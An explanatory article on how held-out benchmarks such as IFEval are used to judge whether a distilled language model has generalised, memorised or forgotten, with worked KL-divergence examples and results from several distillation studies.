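# Held-out benchmarks as a test of whether a distilled language model has generalised, memorised or forgotten

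## What the test is and why it is run

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then often train it further on something narrower, such as medical questions, calls to software tools or a game. A common method for this narrower training is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to match the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher.

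After training, researchers score the student on the narrow task it was trained on, called the target task. Many also score it on a held-out benchmark, a test whose items and task were not used in training and which may be unrelated to the target task. They use this second score to judge how training affected the student's other abilities. Sometimes they also take it as a sign that the student learned something general, though the grounds for this are weaker.

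### Distillation, by way of a grid game

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a model must reach a goal on a 3×3 board without stepping into either of two holes. The model gets a text description of the board and has to infer the rules it isn't given. It plays badly at first, but better with a page of advice that it wrote itself after earlier games. One item warns against cells marked H, but wrongly calls them walls. Another recommends going right and then down.

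The advice takes up room in the model's input, requires computation at every move, and stops working once someone removes it. So the researchers copy the model, leave out the page, and adjust the copy's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, until it plays like the model that has the page. In this method, called context distillation, the teacher sees extra text, such as a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) or worked advice, and the student must behave the same way without it. Teacher and student may start out as the same model. Snell, Klein and Zhong pointed out in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) that the training then relies on the difference between what the two copies see, whereas classical distillation relies on a difference between the teacher's and student's weights.

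Training methods also differ in who writes the text the student trains on. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, takes a fixed set of example answers and makes each token in them more probable. If a teacher wrote the answers, SFT is a form of distillation. In a richer version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens at each position, not just the token in the answer. Both are off-policy training, meaning the text comes from a teacher or a fixed dataset. In on-policy training, the student writes the text, and in on-policy distillation the teacher then supplies its probabilities at every token the student wrote.

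The case for on-policy training rests on a mismatch described in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023). A student trained only on good answers will, when it writes alone, run into partial answers unlike any it trained on, and one early mistake can lead to others. In the grid game, the off-policy student studies routes that the teacher took, while the on-policy student chooses its own route and gets a correction at each square. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy training to watching a grandmaster play chess and on-policy training to having a teacher grade each of your own moves.

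### Forward and reverse KL divergence

To make a student match a teacher, one needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one is KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Write P(x) for the probability that the teacher gives to token x at some position in the text, and Q(x) for the student's. Then, summing over every token in the vocabulary:

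forward KL = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

reverse KL = Σ Q(x) · log( Q(x) / P(x) )

Forward and reverse KL both compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for each token, but they average over different distributions. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises a student that gives low probability to tokens the teacher often produces. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalises a student for producing tokens the teacher almost never produces.

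A vocabulary of three words is enough to show the two pulling apart. The player stands in the middle of the board, with the goal at the lower right and a hole directly to the left. The teacher, which has the advice, splits its probability between the two sensible moves. Two imperfect students try to match it (the logarithms are natural ones):

| | right | down | left | forward KL | reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
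| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

For student A, the forward sum is 0.60·log(0.60/0.40) + 0.39·log(0.39/0.30) + 0.01·log(0.01/0.30), or 0.243 + 0.102 − 0.034 = 0.31. The hole adds little to this sum because the teacher rarely goes there. The terms of the reverse sum are −0.162, −0.079 and 1.020, and the whole penalty comes from the last term, which is the hole's. Forward KL therefore ranks A as the better copy, although A walks into the hole three times in ten. Reverse KL ranks B higher, which is as safe as the teacher but has nearly abandoned a good move.

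Researchers call the second tendency mode-seeking. According to *MiniLLM* (2023), a student trained with reverse KL puts high probability on the teacher's main choices and ignores the minor ones, while forward KL can push it towards text the teacher would never produce. Early distillation work mostly used forward KL, and recent work on language models tends to use reverse KL. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that reverse KL can stay low even when the student matches the teacher poorly on tokens other than the main one, as B does with "down". The choice between the two measures matters because students usually can't copy the teacher exactly, which would make both measures zero.

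In practice, training averages the divergence over all positions in an answer. The choice of direction is separate from the choice of whose text to use, and Agarwal and colleagues tried several combinations. But studies often change both at once. Ye and colleagues, for example, compare reverse KL on the student's text with forward KL on the teacher's. KL divergence also measures drift, or how far training has moved a model's output distribution from where it started.

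### Why the target score is not enough

Suppose the student wins more games after distillation than it did before. It may have learned to read a board and plan around holes, in which case it should also do better on a larger board or one that marks its holes differently. Transfer is this kind of improvement, on cases that are outside the training material but still call for the distilled behaviour. Alternatively, the student may have learned to move "right, then down", which wins often enough when the goal is at the lower right. Memorisation is good performance on trained cases that does not carry over to new ones. Whether the student transfers or memorises, the training may also have damaged abilities unrelated to grids. This loss is called forgetting, and its absence is called retention.

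An in-distribution test, made of examples like those used in training, can give the same score in all of these cases. Snell and colleagues, for example, numbered four classification tasks and trained a student to perform the right task when shown only its number, while the teacher read the full instructions. They then shuffled the numbers and trained again. Two versions of the student scored 68 and 70 per cent on the new numbering, against the teacher's 81. The researchers next gave each student texts from one task under the number of another. A student that followed the number should now do badly at the text's original task, and one version did, scoring 16 per cent. The other still scored 61 per cent. Each number had always appeared with the same kind of text in its training, so it had learned to recognise the task from the text and ignore the number.

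The check that caught this was a variation on the target task. A test of general knowledge would have missed it.

To check whether training has damaged other abilities, researchers usually also test the model on a benchmark unrelated to the target task, most often IFEval, which measures whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained several open models to call software tools correctly. The table gives scores for two of their cases, in per cent. SDFT, the method in the last row, is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model, shown the correct answer.

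| Model | Stage | Tool use | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | before training | 34.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | after SFT | 60.8 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | before training | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | after SDFT | 35.1 | 53.6 |

In the Qwen run, the model's score rose 26.8 points on tool use, the target task, but fell by a mean of 4.7 points across the five unrelated benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues used. These are the run's gain and drop, both measured against the starting model. The falls ranged from 13 points on IFEval, about a quarter of the model's starting score, to about half a point on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Someone who tested only tool use would have called the run a success, and adding Winogrande alone would have revealed almost none of the loss.

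The Llama run shows the opposite problem. Its IFEval score barely moved, but it got much worse at the task it was supposed to learn. Good retention alone doesn't show that distillation worked, because a model given no further training also retains everything.

An unrelated benchmark measures what the model has kept, not whether the new behaviour transfers, but labels tend not to distinguish the two. Ye and colleagues head their IFEval column "Out-of-Distribution", a term for test material that differs from the training material in some stated way. The label is accurate, since IFEval looks nothing like a grid game. A bigger board would also be out-of-distribution, but unlike IFEval it would test the skill the student was meant to acquire.

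### Where the practice comes from

The worry about lost abilities is much older than language models. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on sums involving the number one, then on sums involving two. After a single round of training on the new sums, the network could no longer do the earlier sums properly. This effect became known as catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

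Reporting scores on old and new tasks side by side has a clear forerunner in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013). They trained networks on an old task and then a new one, measured the error on both after every pass through the new data, and plotted one against the other to show how much performance on the old task was lost as the new one improved. The three pairs of tasks ranged from two versions of the same handwritten digits, one with the pixels rearranged, to digits and product reviews. One training technique, dropout, performed best on every pair. The ranking of the network designs changed from pair to pair, an early hint that a result about forgetting may depend on which old task is checked. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) later introduced a method to prevent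 the loss by limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

In those experiments, the researchers knew what the old task was because they had trained the model on it themselves. A large language model has no single old task because it learned its earlier abilities from an enormous body of text, so whoever runs the benchmark has to choose which abilities to test.

The term "context distillation" comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 Anthropic paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues. Their prompt was about 4,600 words long and consisted of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. They trained models to behave as if the prompt were present by minimising the forward KL divergence from the prompted model to the unprompted one. They then tested whether this made the models worse at other tasks, an effect they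 called an "alignment tax". They found a small tax on Lambada, a word-prediction test unrelated to the prompt, and it did not depend strongly on model size. They also found that changing the test's formatting moved scores much more than the prompt did, which makes a small tax hard to interpret.

A year later, Snell and colleagues treated context distillation as a general training method and reported all three kinds of score in one experiment. They taught a model to add eight-digit numbers directly, without writing out the steps. Accuracy rose from 1 to 17 per cent on the sums, and from 17 to 30 per cent on simple word problems that called for addition, which is evidence of transfer. The score on Natural Instructions, a broad collection of language tasks, went from 57 to 58, and the researchers concluded that the model had not lost its ability to follow instructions. But to prevent forgetting,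 they had mixed about 65,000 examples from the same collection into the training, alongside 10,000 examples of addition. The result therefore shows that rehearsal can protect an ability, but it is little evidence of what the addition training would have done without rehearsal.

By 2023 many groups were training small open models on text from ChatGPT and reporting near parity with it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that such students copied ChatGPT's style without gaining its factual accuracy. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 17 before training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations and 10 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Where ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 13 per cent of the time before any training on ChatGPT's output, and the most heavily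 trained student did so 81 per cent of the time. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's because they were responding to style, and most lacked the expertise or the time to check facts.

A less quoted result in the same paper is that the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose to 22 when the researchers trained it on ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 questions in the style of Natural Questions. Imitating ChatGPT on this narrow task improved the model's performance, whereas broad imitation had reduced it because the training data barely covered the task.

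These models were weak by present standards, and the finding does not mean that distillation can pass on only style. In 2025 Thinking Machines reported that an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 400,000 problems with solutions written by a stronger model, solved 60 per cent of AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. In the same article, the company reported that another model's score on questions about a company's internal documents rose from 18 to 43 per cent, while its IFEval score fell from 85 to 45.

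## Choosing what to hold out: new items, harder variants or unrelated tasks

A held-out test can use new items of the trained task, changed or harder variants of it, or an unrelated task. In the grid game, new items would be boards of the same size with the holes in new places, and success on them would be evidence that the student had not just memorised an answer for each board it saw. Larger boards are a variant that tests transfer, and IFEval is an unrelated task that tests retention.

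*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) tested students on new items, harder variants and an unrelated task. The aim was to train models to solve problems with less written reasoning, so the teacher saw some or all of a worked line of reasoning that the student did not see. Some students trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They were tested on new GSM8K problems, then harder maths problems, then graph colouring, a puzzle in which no two connected points may share a colour. Other students trained on colouring graphs that need three or four colours. They were tested on new graphs of the same kind, then graphs that need six colours, then GSM8K.

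GSM8K therefore tests the maths students on new items and the graph students on retention. The problems are the same for both, so interpreting a score requires knowing how they relate to each student's training.

### New items and memorised answers

Testing on new items is most useful when researchers also score the student on the questions it trained on, because the difference between the two gains shows how much of the improvement is specific to those questions. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, did this for judgements about software work. They collected points where a coding agent could take either of two directions, one of which later led to success, and had a model choose without seeing the outcome. The student was a 27-billion-parameter model, and the teacher was a copy of it with the right choice in its prompt. The teacher wrote reasoning that ended in that choice,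 and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities without the hint.

Pan and colleagues split 390 questions into two halves with no software task in common, trained a student on each half and tested it on the other. Training raised accuracy from 48.6 to 92.9 per cent on the questions used for training, and from 42.7 to 62.4 per cent on questions from unseen tasks, where guessing would score 50. The gain was about 44 points on familiar questions and 20 on unfamiliar ones, so less than half of it carried over to new tasks. This comparison is a little rough, because the first pair of scores uses one order of the two options and the second pair averages over both orders. The paper's main figures for the unseen tasks, 30.0 and 47.9 per cent, are lower because they require the right choice in both orders, so the 47.9 is not comparable with the 92.9.

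Learning to answer in the proper form does not seem to explain most of the student's gain, even though the starting model's 42.7 per cent is below chance and unreadable answers count as wrong. When they took whichever option the model gave more probability over the two orders, which always yields an answer, the score still rose from 53 to 74 per cent.

The unseen tasks still came from the same eleven code repositories as the seen ones, so a student model could have learned the habits of a particular project. Ruling that out would require splitting the tasks by repository.

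Pan and colleagues also had the student advise a separate coding agent on 41 tasks outside its training. The agent's success rate was 14.6 per cent without advice, 33.7 per cent with the student's advice and 39.0 per cent with advice that was always right. They did not test advice from the starting model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from distillation. The notes also told the agent to run tests before submitting, which could help regardless of the advice.

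### From number rules to blickets

A variant keeps the behaviour the student should have learned and changes something else. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried a near variant and a far one. It started from a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and let them test other triples to find it. The rule was any three increasing numbers. People who guessed a narrower rule, such as increasing even numbers, and tested only triples that fitted their guess never found out that the real rule was wider.

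Language models often do the same. They find the rule more often when the prompt advises them to take a feature of their last triple and try its opposite. Jhaveri and colleagues recorded the tests that models proposed with this advice, then used SFT on 72,000 of them so that a student would propose such tests without the advice. For comparison, they trained another student on tests from a larger model that was not given the advice.

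The near variant was the same game with hidden rules that were absent from the student's training data. The far one was the Blicket test, which psychologists devised to study how children reason about causes. The player places objects on a machine to work out which ones, the "blickets", switch it on and how they combine. The game has no number rules, but players again do better by running tests that could prove a guess wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues also ran GSM8K to check retention.

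The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The p-value is the probability of seeing a Blicket difference at least this large if training had no effect.

| Model tested | Learned from | Advice in prompt | Number game, new rules | Blicket | p-value | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | no training | no | 21 | 32 | | 91.9 |
| 8B | no training | yes | 36 | 40 | | |
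| 8B | 8B with advice | no | 35 | 34 | 0.67 | 89.9 |
| 8B | 32B without advice | no | 44 | 36 | 0.35 | 93.7 |
| 8B | 32B with advice | no | 59 | 38 | 0.15 | 93.3 |
| 8B | 8B with advice | yes | | 35 | | |
| 32B | no training | no | 41 | 57 | | 93.0 |
| 32B | no training | yes | 61 | 86 | | |
| 32B | 32B with advice | no | 64 | 77 | below 0.0001 | 93.2 |
| 32B | 32B with advice | yes | | 85 | | |

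Every student improved at the number game, although the 14-point gain of the 8B student that learned from its own advised outputs fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). On the Blicket test, only the 32B student's gain was distinguishable from zero. The two tests differed most clearly for the 8B student that learned from the advised 32B model. It nearly tripled its success at the number game but gained six points on the Blicket test, or about 12 games out of 192, which is too few to tell a small transfer from none.

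Jhaveri and colleagues also measured the distilled behaviour directly, as the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's current guess to tests that agreed with it. On the Blicket test, this ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88 for the 32B student and from 0.44 to between 0.48 and 0.53 for the 8B students, though the 8B increase was again not significant. The 32B student had changed how it played as well as winning more often, which makes transfer a better explanation than luck or an unrelated improvement.

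With the advice back in its prompt, the 32B student reached 85 per cent, so training had not made the advice redundant. Restoring the context can also lower accuracy. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave distilled students their original context again in 14 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell in eight of them, and the students missed some questions they had answered correctly without the context. This kind of variant test keeps the questions the same and changes only the prompt.

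The Wason study uses maths both as a largely unrelated task and as a test of transfer. GSM8K requires a single answer at the first attempt, which has little to do with testing one's guesses, and accuracy on it moved by at most 2 points. For the transfer test, Jhaveri and colleagues gave models competition problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and allowed five more attempts. Giving up a wrong idea is close to the distilled behaviour. The 8B student that learned from its own advised outputs solved 60 per cent of the problems from AIME 2025, against 33 per cent for the starting model, and 40 against 30 per cent of a second hard set (p = 0.04 for both). The 32B student's gains, 7 and 2 points, were not significant. These totals cover all six attempts, so they include any improvement on the first.

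The behaviour transferred to retrying maths problems but not detectably to blickets in the 8B student, and the reverse was true in the 32B student, so a claim that a behaviour transfers should specify the variant.

### How much of the teacher's gain carries over

Raw gains are hard to compare between tests on which the teacher itself gained different amounts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, use a distillation ratio, the share of the teacher's improvement that the student picks up:

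distillation ratio = (student's score − starting model's score) / (teacher's score − starting model's score)

If the starting model scores 20, the teacher 60 and the student 52, the ratio is 32/40, or 80 per cent.

They first measured it in a setting where they controlled everything the model had seen. They trained a small model from scratch on arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained a copy of it with reinforcement learning (RL) on problems of 11 to 14 operations, and this copy became the teacher. In RL, a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The student started from the same small model and learned from the teacher by on-policy distillation on the same problems as the teacher.

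On problems of 11 to 14 operations, the range used in training, the distillation ratio was 93 to 96 per cent. On problems of 15 to 17 operations, which neither teacher nor student had been trained on, it was 76 to 86 per cent. Wang and colleagues stress the shortfall, but the result is also good evidence of transfer, because a student that had only memorised its training problems would have a ratio near zero on the longer ones.

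If the model with the advice in its prompt is taken as the teacher, the same formula gives (77 − 57)/(86 − 57), or about 70 per cent, for the 32B student on the Blicket test. It gives 25 per cent for the 8B student that learned from its own advised outputs, but there the teacher's gain is only eight points, so a small error in any of the scores would change the ratio a lot.

Wang and colleagues then moved to Qwen3-8B and real maths problems. They trained three teachers with RL, one on GSM8K and two on the harder MATH and DAPO datasets, and distilled each into a fresh copy of the starting model. On the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues class as in-distribution, the students reached 97.10 per cent of their teachers' scores on average, but they scored 8.56 points below the starting model on the out-of-distribution ones.

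The 97.10 per cent is the student's score divided by the teacher's, not a distillation ratio, so it can be high simply because the student started with a high score. If the starting model scores 90 and the teacher 95, a student that learns nothing still has 95 per cent of the teacher's score, but its distillation ratio is zero. The distillation ratio isn't useful out of distribution either, because the teachers' own scores had fallen by 11.43 points. The formula would give 8.56/11.43, or 75 per cent "transfer", even though both students and teachers got worse.

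To check whether the students had simply copied their teachers' forgetting, Wang and colleagues replaced the RL teachers with Qwen3-32B, a larger model that does better than the starting model on most of the benchmarks, including hard ones. The students now reached 99.34 per cent of the teacher's in-distribution score but still ended 2.96 points below the starting model on the out-of-distribution benchmarks. This loss is much smaller than the loss with the RL teachers, which suggests that those teachers' own forgetting contributed to the larger loss.

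With the same 32B teacher but broader training data, the student beat the starting model on all five benchmarks. The data was 90 per cent GSM8K and 10 per cent OpenR1, a large collection that includes competition maths. On one benchmark, a set of AMC competition problems, the student scored 100 and the teacher 95. Two details weaken the comparison with the earlier results. Once the training data contains competition problems, a competition benchmark is closer to a test on new items than to a harder variant. The AIME scores in this experiment also count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, whereas the earlier scores average over the eight.

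They also tried rehearsal, adding coding prompts for which the starting model was the teacher. This raised the GSM8K student's AIME 2025 score by 6.67 points, to slightly above the starting model's, and lowered its GSM8K score by 0.18 points. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain equals two problems.

A variant can also combine skills that the student learned separately. Wang and colleagues distilled a coding teacher and a long-document teacher into one student. The student's score rose from 92.7 to 96.3 on HumanEval, a coding test, and from 40.5 to 53.7 on LongBench-v2, a test with long documents. On LongBench-v2's questions about long code repositories, which need both skills, it scored 44, the same as before, while the teachers scored 50 and 58. There are only 50 of these questions, so the student answered three fewer correctly than one teacher and seven fewer than the other. Across three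 such combinations, the students scored on average 23.82 per cent below the best teacher on the combined tasks.

Wang and colleagues did not repeat the main training runs, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary between runs.

### Sorting benchmarks by the teachers' scores

The contrast between 97.10 per cent and a loss of 8.56 points depends on how the benchmarks are grouped. In the small-model study, the ranges were fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues grouped the real benchmarks by results, calling a benchmark in-distribution if each of the three RL teachers kept more than 97 per cent of the starting model's score on it, and out-of-distribution otherwise. This put GSM8K and MATH500, a sample of the MATH problems, in the first group and the competition benchmarks AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25 in the second. Thresholds of 95, 96 and 98 per cent give the same split.

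The rule is partly circular. A benchmark counts as out-of-distribution if at least one teacher's score fell on it, so finding that these teachers' scores fall out of distribution comes close to restating the rule. Their students learn to imitate them, so the students' scores will tend to fall on the same benchmarks. Even if training had raised and lowered scores at random, sorting the benchmarks afterwards would still have put the bad results in one group.

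Some of the labels are also odd. MATH500 counts as in-distribution even for the student trained only on GSM8K's easier problems, whereas Kalwar and colleagues, who also trained on GSM8K, class it as out-of-distribution. The AIME benchmarks count as out-of-distribution even for the student trained on DAPO, which consists largely of competition problems.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels describe how the teachers fared and do not establish what lies inside the training distribution. The results still support a weaker finding, that narrow maths training reduced this model's accuracy on competition problems. The split follows the difficulty of the benchmarks, the losses are large, and the students of the 32B teacher also lost accuracy, although that teacher was not used to sort the benchmarks. But sorting benchmarks by the teachers' scores can't show whether distance from the training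 data caused the losses. It would have been safer to fix the groups before training, by difficulty or by source.

### Transfer against retention

The same groups of students also took coding tests. Most of the scores of Wang and colleagues' maths students fell there too, which is a loss of retention in the plain sense. With that result there is a real case for each combination of transfer and retention:

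| | Other abilities kept | Other abilities lost |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour transfers | The 32B student of Jhaveri and colleagues: Blicket 57 to 77, GSM8K 93.0 to 93.2 | The model that Thinking Machines trained on a company's documents: questions about them 18 to 43, IFEval 85 to 45 |
| No transfer detected | The 8B student that learned from the advised 32B model: Blicket 32 to 38 (p = 0.15), GSM8K 91.9 to 93.3 | The maths students of Wang and colleagues: competition maths down 8.56 points, most coding scores down |

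The Thinking Machines model learned from documents rather than from a teacher. It is in the table because answering questions about a document is a different task from predicting its text, so the gain is a modest form of transfer.

Someone who ran only the retention test could not tell the two rows apart. GSM8K held steady for the student that transferred to the Blicket test and for the one that did not detectably do so. An extreme case makes the point exact. Imagine a grid-game student that has stored the teacher's move for every board in its training set and behaves everywhere else as it did before training. If D is the set of training prompts, then:

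student(x) = teacher(x) if x is in D, and starting model(x) otherwise

No IFEval prompt is in D, so the student, a pure memoriser, answers every one exactly as the starting model would and gets the same score. It has perfect retention and no transfer. A perfect generaliser, which plays like the teacher on every possible board of any size and is otherwise unchanged, would also get that score. The IFEval score therefore can't be used to tell the two students apart.

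Training adjusts weights that many abilities share, so no real student is this tidy. The right-hand column of the table gives reason to doubt that IFEval could detect memorisation indirectly, through any extra damage that memorising might do to other abilities compared with generalising. The Thinking Machines model improved on questions it had not trained on but lost 40 points on IFEval.

### Counting recited text

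Other research measures memorisation directly, by counting how often a model reproduces its training text word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained models on a million passages of web text. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and let it continue with its most probable token at every step. They counted the passage as memorised if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly.

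The 12-billion-parameter teacher had memorised 0.33 per cent of the passages. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the text in the ordinary way had memorised 0.17 per cent, and a distilled student of the same size 0.07 per cent. The student also predicted new text slightly better than the ordinary model. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary model had not, the student had memorised only 18.

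Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method trains the model to predict. Ordinary training pushes the model to put all its probability on the token that comes next in the passage, even where it has no good basis for predicting it. Distillation trains the student only to match the teacher's spread of probabilities, and a small student that can't match a confident teacher can stay uncertain. In line with this, a student trained on text the teacher had written, without the teacher's probabilities, inherited 50 of the teacher's own memorised passages instead of 18. Its overall memorisation rate was still 0.07 per cent.

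*From Teacher to Student* (Singh, 2025) found the same ordering in older, smaller models trained on answers to instructions. Students with 760 million parameters reproduced text verbatim in 52 per cent of cases after SFT on the original answers, 47 per cent after forward-KL distillation and 9 per cent after reverse-KL distillation. Singh also measured how many words the models' answers shared with the reference answers. The reverse-KL student scored much lower than the SFT student on training questions (0.45 against 0.78) but higher on new ones (0.36 against 0.31). Singh's rates of verbatim reproduction are far higher than those of Borkar and colleagues, but the percentages aren't comparable because the two studies used different texts, models and amounts of training.

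Verbatim reproduction matters for privacy and copyright, but it is a poor measure of whether a student learned a behaviour, because a student can memorise a task without reciting anything. The answers in Pan and colleagues' study are single letters, so counting 50-token matches would do little to explain the 30-point difference between trained and unseen questions. In Snell and colleagues' study, the student that recognised each task from its texts and ignored the task number also took a shortcut that involves no recitation. The measure is even less suited to on-policy training, because the student writes the answers itself and there is no fixed set to recite.

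### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) use "memorizes" in yet another sense in the title of their paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where it means failing on a variant of the training task rather than reciting text. They trained a model on a card game in which the player must combine four cards to make 24, with jack, queen and king each counting as 10. They then tested transfer by counting these cards as 11, 12 and 13. RL raised the model's score under the new rule and SFT lowered it, and a navigation task showed the same pattern.

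Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that much of the failure came from training prompts that always gave the same instructions, so a model could do well without using them. When they varied the instructions and added worked reasoning to the example answers, SFT matched or beat RL on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

Other results also fit the slogan badly. Jhaveri and colleagues used only SFT, and their 32B student applied its way of testing guesses on number tasks to blicket tasks as well. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the RL teachers lost the most on competition maths, 11.43 points against 8.56 for the students distilled from them. When Wang and colleagues trained one model on several kinds of maths at once, it lost 15.73 points with RL and 11.18 with distillation from several teachers.

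RL did do better than distillation in a small experiment of theirs with invented arithmetic operations. Models practised operations A and B separately and then had to apply one after the other, in combinations left out of training. After brief SFT, RL on both operations reached 93 and 90 per cent on the two possible orders, averaged over five runs. Distillation from separate teachers reached 78 and 74 per cent. The teachers themselves scored only 1 or 2 per cent, so the distilled students did far better than they could have by copying them.

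The masked-reasoning study by Kalwar and colleagues supports the slogan's claim about SFT. Its SFT students improved on new problems like those in training but did consistently worse than the on-policy students on the out-of-distribution sets. SFT and the on-policy method differ both in where the training text comes from and in whether the student matches single tokens or whole probability distributions, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

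## What an instruction-following benchmark measures and what it misses

Researchers rely on IFEval to check retention, although it can't distinguish a student model that memorised from one that generalised. It is a narrower test of instruction following than its name suggests. A program checks whether each answer has a certain form, but nothing checks the quality of the content.

### From one answer to four scores

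*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that short programs can grade. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a model that grades another model can be wrong. IFEval therefore leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone" and uses 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as staying under a word limit, avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. Later papers usually call these instructions constraints.

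The test has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. Zhou and colleagues made the prompts by attaching randomly chosen constraints to simple requests. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, which they removed, and to reword the rest. Then they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

Suppose a prompt asks for a dinner invitation with no commas and no capital letters, ending with the exact words "see you at eight". The model opens with "Sure, here is your invitation:" and then writes an invitation that meets all three constraints. The strict check runs on the raw answer, including the opening line, which contains a comma and a capital letter, so two constraints fail and only the ending passes.

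The loose check runs on eight versions of the answer: the original, and every combination of deleting the first line, deleting the last line and removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text. A constraint passes if any version satisfies it. The invitation has no commas or capitals once its opening line is deleted, so all three constraints pass.

Here is that answer with two others, also invented:

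| Request | Constraints | Followed (strict) | Followed (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner invitation, as above | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Essay with a marked title and at least 300 words; the answer has the title but only 250 words | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| List of planets in JSON, a data format; the answer is valid JSON | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose constraints the model followed in full. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that it followed. The same three answers therefore have four scores:

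prompt-level strict = 1/3 = 33 per cent

instruction-level strict = 3/6 = 50 per cent

prompt-level loose = 2/3 = 67 per cent

instruction-level loose = 5/6 = 83 per cent

The loose score can't be lower than the strict one, because the original answer is among the eight versions. But it can be too high. For example, an answer ten words over its limit passes if its first line has twelve words, because one version omits that line. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

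Real models show smaller but still large gaps. GPT-4 scored 76.89, 83.57, 79.30 and 85.37 per cent in 2023, in the same order as above. PaLM 2 S, a weaker model, ranged from 43.07 to 59.11 per cent. That 16-point spread comes from a single set of answers and is larger than the 13 points Qwen2.5-3B lost on IFEval after its tool-use training.

Papers differ in which score they report. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) gives all four, while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives only the two strict ones. This doesn't affect a before-and-after comparison within one paper if it uses the same score throughout, but "IFEval scores" from different papers may not be comparable.

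### Why it became the usual held-out test

IFEval needs only 541 answers and a scoring script, which always gives the same answer the same score. Judge models are less dependable. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) report that scores on ComplexBench, which relies partly on a judge model, vary by up to 2 per cent when the same judge regrades the same answers with a different random seed. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), judge models scored 0.609 at deciding whether answers met their constraints, against 0.755 for people. IFEval also has little to do with mathematics, games and tool use, which are common target tasks, so it can serve as the unrelated benchmark in many studies.

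Another reason is that models learn to follow instructions late in training. Thinking Machines divides training into pre-training, which teaches language and general knowledge; mid-training, which adds specialist knowledge; and post-training, which brings out behaviour such as following instructions. If further training disturbs the most recently learned behaviour first, IFEval scores should fall before scores on knowledge tests, giving early warning of damage.

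Several experiments have found that fine-tuning can harm instruction following much more than knowledge. In one, *SelfAug* (2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions from retrieved documents. Instruction following got much worse, while scores on knowledge tests barely moved, and with some training methods rose. The paper concludes that forgetting in language models is mostly a loss of instruction following.

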